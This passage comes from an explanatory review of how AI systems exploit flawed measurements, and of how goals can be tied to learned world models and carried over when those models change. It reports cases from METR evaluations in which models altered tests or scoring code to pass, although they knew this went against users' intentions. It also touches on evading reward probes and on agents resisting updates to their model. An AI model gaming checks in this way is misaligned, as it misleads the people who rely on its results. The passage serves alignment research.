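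Versions of the Qwen3 model that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models may work out each step afresh because they no longer see their earlier reasoning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can still do a simpler task, adding one to a written counter, under conditions where they fail to keep a running total.

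The running-total task gave the model all the facts it needed. If the model inferred anything from the errors, it was probably that the text came from someone who makes mistakes. This fits the theory of Ortega and colleagues, in which the hidden fact can be about the writer, but it supports the theory less strongly than the latitude experiment does.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that the smallest model they tested tended to repeat the most frequent choice in the history it was shown. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of choices among ten buttons in which one button appeared repeatedly. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning reduced the small model's rate from 70%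 to 35%.

All of these are errors of inference, and the models had no incentive to make them because they gained nothing by them. In one respect the models are more deluded than Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, which need not believe anything false. A model-based utility function would help only if the underlying model treated the agent's actions as interventions. Otherwise, a robot could write "bedroom cleaned" in its log, later mistake the entry for a report from someone who had checked, and give itself the highest score.

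### Acting on the measurement

A flawed measurement can shape a system's behaviour even if the system never tampers with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the research non-profit MIRI, describes a case that OpenAI reported in April 2026. A reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained on these scores learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train new models, and several models came to mention such creatures excessively.

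There was an incentive, but nothing suggests intent. Training strengthened whatever scored well, as in Turner's account, and the models did not need to know that a score existed. The failure is close to model exploitation, because the reward model was a learned model of good answers and was wrong about goblins. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for any exploitable model of the world, there is a reward function that an agent could hack with the same pair of policies, but the reverse does not always hold.

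Some systems go further and change the measurement itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of models from several developers on tasks in software development and AI research. METR had first tried the tasks on people to make sure that the instructions were clear. Some models tried to raise their scores by altering the tests or the scoring code, or by finding an existing answer that the evaluators used for checking, and METR reports that these attempts often succeeded.

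Changing the scoring code is the closest of these cases to the delusion box. In both, an agent's action breaks the connection between a score and what the score should measure. But Ring and Orseau's agent receives the falsified signal, while a model in an evaluation may never see its score. It may be acting on a habit from training, when passing tests earned reward. The model also alters a result that other people rely on, so it misleads them rather than itself.

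METR rejects the explanation that the models misunderstood what users wanted, because when asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew their behaviour went against users' intentions. Clearer instructions did not reliably help. In a comparison of prompts in MIRI's overview, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original wording and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

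This is evidence of intent but not conclusive, because a model can state the right course of action and fail to follow it. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to use a standard formula to work out which button was best to press. It did so correctly 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed the best button only 21% of the time. It usually chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. Similarly, a model that condemns cheating in conversation may not have used that knowledge while it was working. But the version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested did take its beliefs about the grader into account when choosing what to do.

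A model-based utility function could in principle have prevented the tampering. An agent whose goal was a working program would predict that changing the test would leave the program broken, so it would gain nothing by changing it. But the developers would have to identify "the program works" in the agent's learned model and separate it from "the tests pass", which is true in nearly all the same cases. They would also need an agent that uses that learned model to score its plans. METR tested language models, which reinforcement learning rewards for the result of a measurement. If the reward came instead from another network's estimate of whether the program works, that estimate would be one more measurement the language model could influence.

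## Ways of telling a system which part of its model is meant

Hibbard left open how an agent would match its designers' description to a structure in its learned model. Engineers now have several methods that partly solve this problem for neural networks. They differ mainly in what a person has to provide: labelled events, a picture, a sentence, or examples that help locate a concept inside the network.

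### Labelled events and a reward predictor

The Dreamer agents learn a world model from experience and train a small extra network, the reward head, to predict reward from the model's internal state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports an experiment with the third version in which researchers blocked one training signal at a time. The agent relied mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations and less on predicting reward. The structure the goal is attached to therefore forms largely independently of the goal, as in Hibbard's design.

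Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the fourth version to the video game Minecraft. They had 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with a log of events in the game. From the log they defined 20 tasks and labelled the moments at which a player completed one. A large network learned to predict the next video frame in compressed form. The reward head read that network's output *hₜ* and learned to predict the labels *r* for the present step and the next eight by minimising

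−Σₙ ln P(*rₜ₊ₙ* | *hₜ*)

The penalty for each label is about 0.1 if the head gave the correct label a 90% probability, and about 2.3 if it gave that label 10%.

Hafner and colleagues then froze the large network and trained a policy entirely on gameplay that the network generated, with the reward head scoring each step. In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent that was built on Google's Gemma 3 and only imitated the contractors made the pickaxe in 11% of games.

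Training on imagined reward improved results in the real game, so the reward head's signal remained useful under that much optimisation. But a penalty limited the optimisation by keeping the policy close to the contractors' behaviour.

Two design choices keep the goal from distorting the model's predictions. The part of the network that holds the task can read the model's states but cannot influence the frames it predicts. Half of the training sequences show a player completing a task, but Hafner and colleagues trained the model to predict frames only on the other half, which they drew from all the recordings, to avoid "optimistic generations". Similarly, a robot that had learned about bedrooms only from recordings of successful cleaning might predict a clean room whatever it did.

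Heavier optimisation could exploit the model's remaining errors. Items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. A policy that learned to turn an imagined stone into a diamond would collect the reward, much as the Doom controller benefited from fireballs that went out.

The model also uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play. A minute after a household robot built this way left the bedroom, its model would no longer represent the room, so its designers could not attach a goal to that representation, however many labels they supplied.

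### A picture of the goal

A designer without labelled events can show the agent a picture of the desired result. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder turns an image into about 360,000 numbers. They then used 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a predictor of how these numbers change when the arm moves. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had proposed this kind of model as part of a wider design for intelligent machines.

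The planner looks for the actions with the lowest cost:

cost(*a*₁, …, *a_T*) = ‖P(*a*₁, …, *a_T*; *s*, *z*) − *z_g*‖₁

Here *z* is the encoded camera image, *s* is the position of the arm's gripper, and *z_g* is the encoded goal picture. P gives the predicted encoding after the actions. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between matching numbers in the predicted encoding and *z_g*.

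The planner searches by sampling random actions, keeping the ones that score best, sampling again near them, and repeating. The arm carries out the first action in the resulting plan, then the system takes a new image and plans again. With ten rounds of 800 samples, planning each action took 16 seconds.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task per lab. The arm always reached a position shown in a picture. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. For the pick-and-place task, the experimenters supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, which may be why the arm succeeded more often at this task than at grasping alone.

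The cost was only an approximate guide, even for simple movements. In one reaching task, it was lowest for an action that went in the right direction but was about half as long as the correct one. The experimenters had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

The need for intermediate pictures seems to be general. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 and four other encoders. With the usual five-step predictions, the models ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten control steps away, while the task goals were 16 to 53 steps away. For distant goals, plans based only on the model's predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes. Nearby subgoals from an expert raised this to 76%, but a predictor 81 times larger did not extend the reliable range. A household robot would probably need more than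 one picture of a clean bedroom.

Searching longer can make plans worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, examined a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach the place shown in a goal picture. The planner's current plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the plan's predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

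The remedy is a small network that infers which actions should have produced the predicted states. The planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match the inferred ones, which raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

That remedy deals with wrong predictions, but the distance to the goal picture can also be a bad measure of success. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes two plans, one that left a cube 10 cm from its target and one that left it 1.5 cm away. The researchers carried out both plans in the simulator and encoded the actual results. In the encoding, the worse result was 207 from the goal and the better one was 345, so even a perfect predictor would have led the planner to choose the worse plan. In another case, a robot failed when the planner received images with an altered appearance and succeeded when the researchers restored the original one, although the physical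 situation was the same.

A picture specifies everything it shows. A photograph of a clean bedroom taken in the morning also shows sunlight on the floor, and the formula gives dirt no more weight than sunlight.

### A written description

A sentence can mention the dirt and leave out the sunlight. To score a sentence against an image, engineers use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used one called CLIP. It turns a sentence into a vector *t* and an image into a vector *v*, and its training makes the two vectors similar when the sentence describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

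reward = (*t* · *v*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with this reward, using one-sentence prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of them judged 100 recordings for each of eight tasks. The humanoid succeeded every time at five tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of recordings and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. CLIP also depended on a realistic picture, and success at kneeling was only 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera angle.

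This reward is a function of the camera image, as with Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, so a stored picture of a kneeling robot would get the same reward as kneeling. *Grounded World Model* (2026) instead applies the sentence to the agent's predictions. Its world model predicts futures in the internal representation of a video-language model, and the planner uses the same cosine formula to compare each one with the sentence.

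Larger and more specialised scorers also make serious mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed in part to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have placed it, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rephrasing the instruction can change the reward for the same recording.

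Optimisation makes such mistakes matter more. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's rewards earned high rewards without ever completing its task. Designers would notice that failure quickly, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames and an instruction and estimates the probability of success. During training, the robot's success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the simulator itself supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase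 small enough to be due to chance. The Robometer-trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty reweights each outcome *x* by its reward:

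new probability of *x* ∝ old probability of *x* · exp(reward of *x* / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot told to clean the bedroom does so 20% of the time, cleans the study instead 15% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing. A reward model gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the robot cleans the bedroom 41% of the time after training and the study 25% of the time. The reward model ranked the outcomes correctly, but cleaning the study still became more common because it scored far above doing nothing.

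The usual test of a reward model can miss this problem. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The overall score was higher because most failures were of other kinds and were easy to recognise.

The formula also lets designers check for the problem in advance, because it needs only examples of the untrained policy's behaviour. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and Luo and colleagues predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

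They largely eliminated the increase in wrong-drawer failures by rendering each recording again before scoring it, with every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit. This method needs no labels, but it requires a way to identify the objects in the scene and redraw the scene with some of them back where they started.

### Concepts found inside the network

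A trained network may already contain a quantity that corresponds to what its designers want. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes using it directly in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for the intended goal.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
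3. Rewire that process so that it aims at the concept.

The strategy assumes that the network's concepts correspond to human ones and that the network contains a general search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth expects that designers would more often have to build the goal from the network's concepts than find it ready-made, and that they would have to repeat the rewiring during training. He does not consider the strategy robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. A related post, *the pointer resolution problem*, points out that a network's concept of what people care about might exist but be very fuzzy.

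Readers of Wentworth's post questioned whether trained networks will contain a search process of this kind. One cited the chess engine Stockfish, which speeds up its search with rules that help only when the goal is to win. Those rules would be of little use if someone changed the goal to keeping as many pawns as possible. Another argued that if a system considers only a few plans, most of the work goes into proposing them, so changing how it chooses between them might achieve little.

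The reply was that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. People also seem able to use the same general planning ability for very different jobs.

The dispute is about search that arises inside a network during training. Engineers wrote V-JEPA 2's search procedure themselves and can retarget it by changing the goal image.

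An early experiment changed what a network pursued without finding any search process in it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that moved through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while running, with the cheese present and absent, and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations during a run, the network ignored the cheese.

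The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. It therefore seems to have represented cheese at a particular place rather than cheese in general. A similar vector for the top right corner made the network more strongly attracted to that corner and often worked in other mazes.

More recent work uses internal concepts as rewards. The usual tool is a probe, a small network trained to read a concept from another network's activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a two-layer probe to study how language models organize reward information internally.

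Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Gemma answered questions that called for long factual replies, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims by searching the web. Probes learned to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and received

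reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judged the first two factors. A separate probe estimated the third, the probability that the retraction or correction had resolved the problem.

With the probes still used to flag claims and choose the best of 32 attempted repairs, the trained system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this reduction came from the surrounding system, with 35 percentage points from leaving corrections in the text, which made Gemma more careful in the rest of its answer, and 13 from the repairs themselves. The other 10 came from Gemma's own writing. Gemma still made about 63 claims per answer, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

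The probes picked up information that was missing from Gemma's written ratings. In a test with 256 attempted repairs per claim, choosing a repair by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by those ratings. With the probes, computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini for every check.

A model trained against a probe might learn to evade it. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model could affect its score only through what it wrote. When they used probes on the trained model's own activations to select repairs, the repairs were just as successful, which suggests that the signal was intact after 360 training steps. They accept that further optimisation could make evasion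 easier than honest improvement. The final evaluation also relied on Gemini, so it could share any systematic errors in the training labels, although they audited samples by hand.

### The methods compared

| Method | What people supply | What the goal attaches to | What happens when the model is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Recordings with labelled events | A small network that reads the world model's states | Hafner and colleagues note that training on the labels has to continue, or the predictor may stop working |
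| Goal image | A picture, often with intermediate ones | The picture's position in the encoder's representation | A new encoder has to process the picture again, needs a new predictor, and may rank outcomes differently |
| Written description | A sentence | A direction in a representation shared by text and images | The same sentence can give a different reward: with "kneeling", Rocamonde and colleagues had 0% success using three smaller CLIP models and 100% using the largest |
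| Steering vector | Two contrasting situations | A difference between activations | Researchers have to compute it again and test it |
| Probe | Examples with verdicts | A pattern in a network's activations | It may still work after light training, as Prasad and colleagues found, but needs testing and perhaps refitting |

Each method ties the goal to an internal signal that tracks the intended thing on the data seen so far. The methods rely on examples, or on links between images and text that a network learned earlier, so the signal may instead track anything that was correlated with the intended thing in those data. As with model exploitation, optimising hard for the signal can lead to situations where it no longer tracks the intended thing.

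## What happens to a goal when the model changes

Each method in the previous section ties a goal to something inside one particular model. A robot that keeps learning will sooner or later replace that model, and the new one may contain nothing that corresponds to what the goal mentions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that its model uses to describe the world. If the agent's utility function assigns numbers to the states of an old ontology and the agent adopts a new one, the new states have no numbers, and the agent can't plan until they do.

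De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but a quantum model of the same region might not include atoms. AIXI never has this problem, because it receives the same kind of reward signal whatever it believes about physics. But de Blanc wants the goal to refer to the world, for much the same reasons as Hibbard.

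### Translating the old goal

De Blanc worked out a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *Tˣ* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model's tables are *T₀ˣ* and *A₀*, and the new model's are *T₁ˣ* and *A₁*.

The method looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so φ(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *s*′. Each new state then receives the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

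*u₁*(*s*) = Σ φ(*s*′ | *s*) · *u₀*(*s*′), summed over the old states *s*′

To choose φ, he adds a map ψ in the opposite direction and measures how well each model can simulate the other. The old model simulates the new one in three steps: φ translates the current state, the old table for the action predicts the next state, and ψ translates the result back. This prediction should be close to the new model's own. The new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way, and the two should predict similar observations. The best pair of maps minimises the total mismatch:

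Σₓ D(*T₁ˣ* ‖ ψ*T₀ˣ*φ) + D(*A₁* ‖ *A₀*φ) + Σₓ D(*T₀ˣ* ‖ φ*T₁ˣ*ψ) + D(*A₀* ‖ *A₁*ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution *Q* approximates another, *P*:

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *Pᵢ* · ln(*Pᵢ* / *Qᵢ*)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. If *P* makes one outcome certain, the divergence is −ln of the probability that *Q* gives that outcome, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. If *Q* gives that outcome zero probability, the divergence is infinite. To compare whole tables, the method adds the divergences for every starting state.

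The test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, can step left or right, and sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. De Blanc ran a simple search from random starting maps ten times, and the best result was:

| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Utility |
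|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The simulation is rough because the old corridor is one place shorter. When the agent steps right from place 2, it arrives at place 3, but the translated prediction gives place 3 a probability of only 0.283 and place 4 a probability of 0.715. This adds about 1.26 to the mismatch.

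De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old corridor, whose two middle places return to themselves about 85% of the time. But in the new corridor, place 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. The goal still carries over because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the sensor can identify.

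### Harder corridors

Suppose instead that the designers wanted the robot at place 3 of the old corridor. The same map gives place 4 of the new corridor a utility of 1 and place 3 about 0.5, so the robot goes to place 4. This is right if the designers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both phrases describe place 3 in the old corridor, so we can't tell from the old utility function which one they meant.

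Suppose the end walls are folding screens, and removing them reveals that the corridor is a ring on which the sensor always reads "neither end". The old model predicts that a robot at the right end will see "right end", but the new model assigns that reading zero probability in every state. The last term of the mismatch is then infinite for every choice of maps, so the method cannot rank the maps.

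Allowing for a small chance of a misreading makes the mismatch finite but doesn't solve the problem, because turning the ring by one place leaves the new model unchanged. So for any best map, another equally good map puts the "right end" one place further round. Either the best map gives every place the same utility, or several maps tie and the random starting point of the search decides where the robot goes. A robot that stopped and reported that its goal no longer made sense would be more useful.

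A third case involves self-delusion again. The robot discovers that an arm movement, which its old model treated as having no effect, holds a picture of the right-hand wall in front of its camera. When the robot is at the left end with the picture up, the new model makes the reading "right end" certain, while in the old model only the right end produces that reading. This state contributes −ln *p* to the second term of the mismatch, where *p* is the probability that φ maps it to the old right end. The state's utility is also *p*. Setting *p* to zero would make the mismatch infinite, so the method has to assign some utility to holding up the picture.

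The terms for movement lower *p*, because a robot at the left end with a picture up still moves like a robot at the left end. If the old model had allowed for a 1% chance of misreading, *p* could be zero with a penalty of 4.6. But the method matches models partly by what the agent will see, so it tends to assign the same value to states that look alike, even when the new model distinguishes them.

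De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for discussion. He calls it ad hoc, notes that it applies only to one class of models, and says it needs too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states vary continuously. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values.

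In practice, he imagines designers describing a family of ontologies in advance and translating the utility function into each of them before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have one complete utility function from the start, which would remove its motive to block an update that scores badly by its present goal, at least for ontologies the designers had thought of.

Hibbard's design instead keeps the designers' description and matches it to each new model, so there is no need to translate the old utility function. "The right end" matches place 5 of the longer corridor but nothing on the ring, which at least makes the failure visible. However, the design works only if the matching procedure can find what the description refers to in the new model.

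### The diamond maximiser

Researchers at MIRI study this difficulty by imagining a machine that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because its definition seems exact. A carbon atom counts if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, scores an agent by the number of such atoms, added up over time. This goal avoids the further questions about what people value that a goal like "flourishing humans" would raise.

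Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the term "ontology identification" for the general task of finding, within a model of the world, the ontology in which a goal is stated. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia entry mostly by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, separates two obstacles to giving an agent a goal about diamonds. The designers may not know where the agent's model represents diamonds, or what diamonds ultimately consist of. Either obstacle can remain after the other is removed. For example, designers with a perfect theory of physics could still be unable to read the model.

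Designers know what the output of one of AIXI's candidate programs means, because it has to match the webcam's signal, but they don't know what the program's internal workings represent. Arbital gives an extreme example in which the best predictor simulates a large universe and uses a civilisation inside it to forecast the signal. A utility function that counts diamonds would have to locate that civilisation and identify what its members believed about diamonds in the outside world.

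One suggestion is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language its designers can read, such as the dynamic Bayesian networks Hibbard had in mind. A program could then search the model for things with the right structure, such as objects with four bonds to objects of the same kind, and the designers could rerun the search each time the model changed. But the network that predicts best might be simulating another program that the designers cannot read.

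**What diamonds consist of.** For this obstacle, Arbital assumes the designers can read the model perfectly. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so they build an agent, "AIXI-atomic", that considers only universes of classical atoms. Its model marks every carbon atom with the number 6 and lists the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the atoms marked 6 whose lists include four other atoms marked 6.

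Then the agent observes the results of experiments in nuclear physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest remaining explanation is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the hypothetical universe that contains this computer, and its effect on our universe is unpredictable.

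Adding quantum hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function returns 0 for them because they contain no 6s. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe. Every action scores 0 there, so the agent chooses its actions entirely by their effects in the one-in-a-million case where carbon atoms are basic.

A person would simply say that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. They would still have to choose whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon. The old definition doesn't settle this. Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who knows only people and rocks can use the word "person" without difficulty. Once they describe people in terms of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how much a being matters if it has only some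 of these, and learning more about chimpanzees won't settle that.

An agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to identify them in the new model. If it can no longer identify carbon atoms there, it may not be able to identify its programmers either.

### Rescuing the goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that something else in the same way. For example, people who want the world to be warm, for its own sake, might discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they should accept that the moving particles are the warmth they wanted, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that their wish was empty.

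Both responses are consistent, and Arbital concedes that wanting to be consistent can't decide between them. It appeals instead to the intuition of someone still undecided, who would presumably find it odd to end up valuing nothing.

The rule is harder to apply when the old concept covered two different things. If people had valued the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as one kind of warmth, they would have to decide whether both still counted. The rule can also rescue the wrong thing. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric made warmth good could look for its nearest real equivalent, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests starting again from the original feeling about warmth.

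This advice requires an original feeling to go back to. People who stop believing in caloric still like warm rooms, but AIXI-atomic has only a line of code that counts 6s. Designers could store the examples or description from which they first derived an agent's goal, so that it has something to go back to. The agent would then need a way to match them to the new model, which is the task the rule was supposed to help with.

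### Splintering concepts

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that work in one model break down in another. The usual cause is a move to a finer model, in which one old situation corresponds to many new ones. His *“Generalised” models* gives examples from physics, such as the move from the ideal gas laws to models of bouncing atoms and then to quantum models. Armstrong also mentions a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia existed, they had little need to choose between loyalty to Croatia and to Yugoslavia.

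His remedy is concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes this as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general one, and argues that aligned AI needs this ability. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to the work, adds that people have this ability to some degree but an aligned AI would need more of it, because training data is never sufficient.

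The cleaning robot's training data can fit many different definitions of "clean". Suppose people labelled floors "clean" if they had no visible dirt, few germs and no smell, and "dirty" if they had visible dirt, many germs and a smell, and the data included no other floors. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of floor, so six kinds never appeared, and there are 2⁶, or 64, ways to label all eight that fit the data. With five such features, there are more than a billion.

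A preference for simple rules sharply reduces the number of candidates, but "no visible dirt", "few germs" and "no smell" are equally simple and fit the data equally well. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a more general objection. If a system could learn to extend human concepts from a narrow, finite set of examples, and this required understanding human values, where would the information about those values come from? A reader replied that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. The robot can infer from that assumption that one of the three rules may be right, but not which one.

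The missing information has to come from a person, though the robot may not need much of it. The robot could describe a floor that has germs and a smell but no visible dirt, and ask whether it counts as clean. Two questions at most would settle which of the three rules to use. This works only if the robot notices, before it acts, that its concept has split, and if the owner has an opinion. An owner who has never thought about germs may not have one yet.

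### Goals that need no translation

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposes a design in which the goal is defined on one coarse model that never changes. The agent can learn more detailed models, provided they refine the coarse one. Each detailed model comes with a map *f* that assigns each of its states to a coarse state. The reward for a detailed state *s* is then *r*(*f*(*s*)), where *r* is a reward function on the coarse states. De Blanc's method has to find a map after the model changes, whereas in Kosoy's design every model in the agent's prior already has one.

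The coarse model has to allow for many possible worlds, so for each state and action it gives a set of permitted probability distributions over the next coarse state, rather than a single one. A detailed hypothesis qualifies only if its predictions, translated by *f*, stay within these sets.

For the cleaning robot, the coarse states might be "clean" and "dirty". The coarse model might allow a clean room to get dirty with any probability, but require that moving the camera leaves the room as it was. One detailed hypothesis could describe visible dust, and another could describe germs, air currents and visitors. Each would come with its own map from its states to "clean" and "dirty".

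The restrictions can rule out some wrong maps. Suppose *f* labelled a room "clean" whenever the camera showed a tidy picture. Pointing the camera at a photograph of a tidy room would then change the coarse state from "dirty" to "clean". The coarse model does not allow this change, so the hypothesis would not qualify.

It is difficult to decide how strict the coarse model should be. If it is too strict, the agent, like AIXI-atomic, has no hypothesis that describes the real world sensibly. If it is too loose, the same detailed model qualifies with several different maps, for example one in which "clean" means free of dust and another in which it means free of germs. These hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent cannot learn from experience which one to use. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when its hypotheses are ambiguous in this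 way.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* instead rejects an assumption behind the crisis, that a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function over complete physical configurations of the universe. Under that assumption, a new theory of physics changes what the function applies to. In the paper's alternative, the agent assigns expected utilities directly to claims it can already think about, such as "the floor is clean", and extends them to new claims as it learns to think about those.

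The agent then doesn't have to rebuild its goal from the bottom up, but it still has to value the new distinctions. Suppose a floor without visible dirt is worth 0.7, and the robot learns that 30% of such floors have germs. The expected utilities have to satisfy

0.7 = 0.3 × (value with germs) + 0.7 × (value without germs)

Both values could be 0.7, which would mean germs don't matter, or the value could be 0 with germs and 1 without, which would mean only germs matter. The equation keeps the new values consistent with the old one but doesn't determine which pair is right.

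### Whether the problem is overstated

People have kept their values through several revolutions in physics. They kept using tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the diamond example creates most of the difficulty, because it encourages designers to write a model of the world by hand and point to diamond in it. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could relearn the meaning in the same way under a new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently made the same objection.

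This is a good argument against taking AIXI-atomic as a forecast, since nobody now builds a large AI system by fixing a list of basic objects and counting the ones marked 6. But the comparison with people supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. People kept their everyday model, with its tables and friends, and added physics as a tool for particular questions. They did not translate their values into quantum mechanics, and no one has ever had to specify which movements of particles count as pain.

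An agent could probably keep its goal in the same way, as long as it kept the level of description in which the goal is stated. Arbital makes a similar point about "multi-level maps", in which an agent thinks about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It adds that there was no formal theory of how to reason with such maps. A system that learns to predict will keep the everyday level if that level helps it predict, and how often that happens is partly an empirical question.

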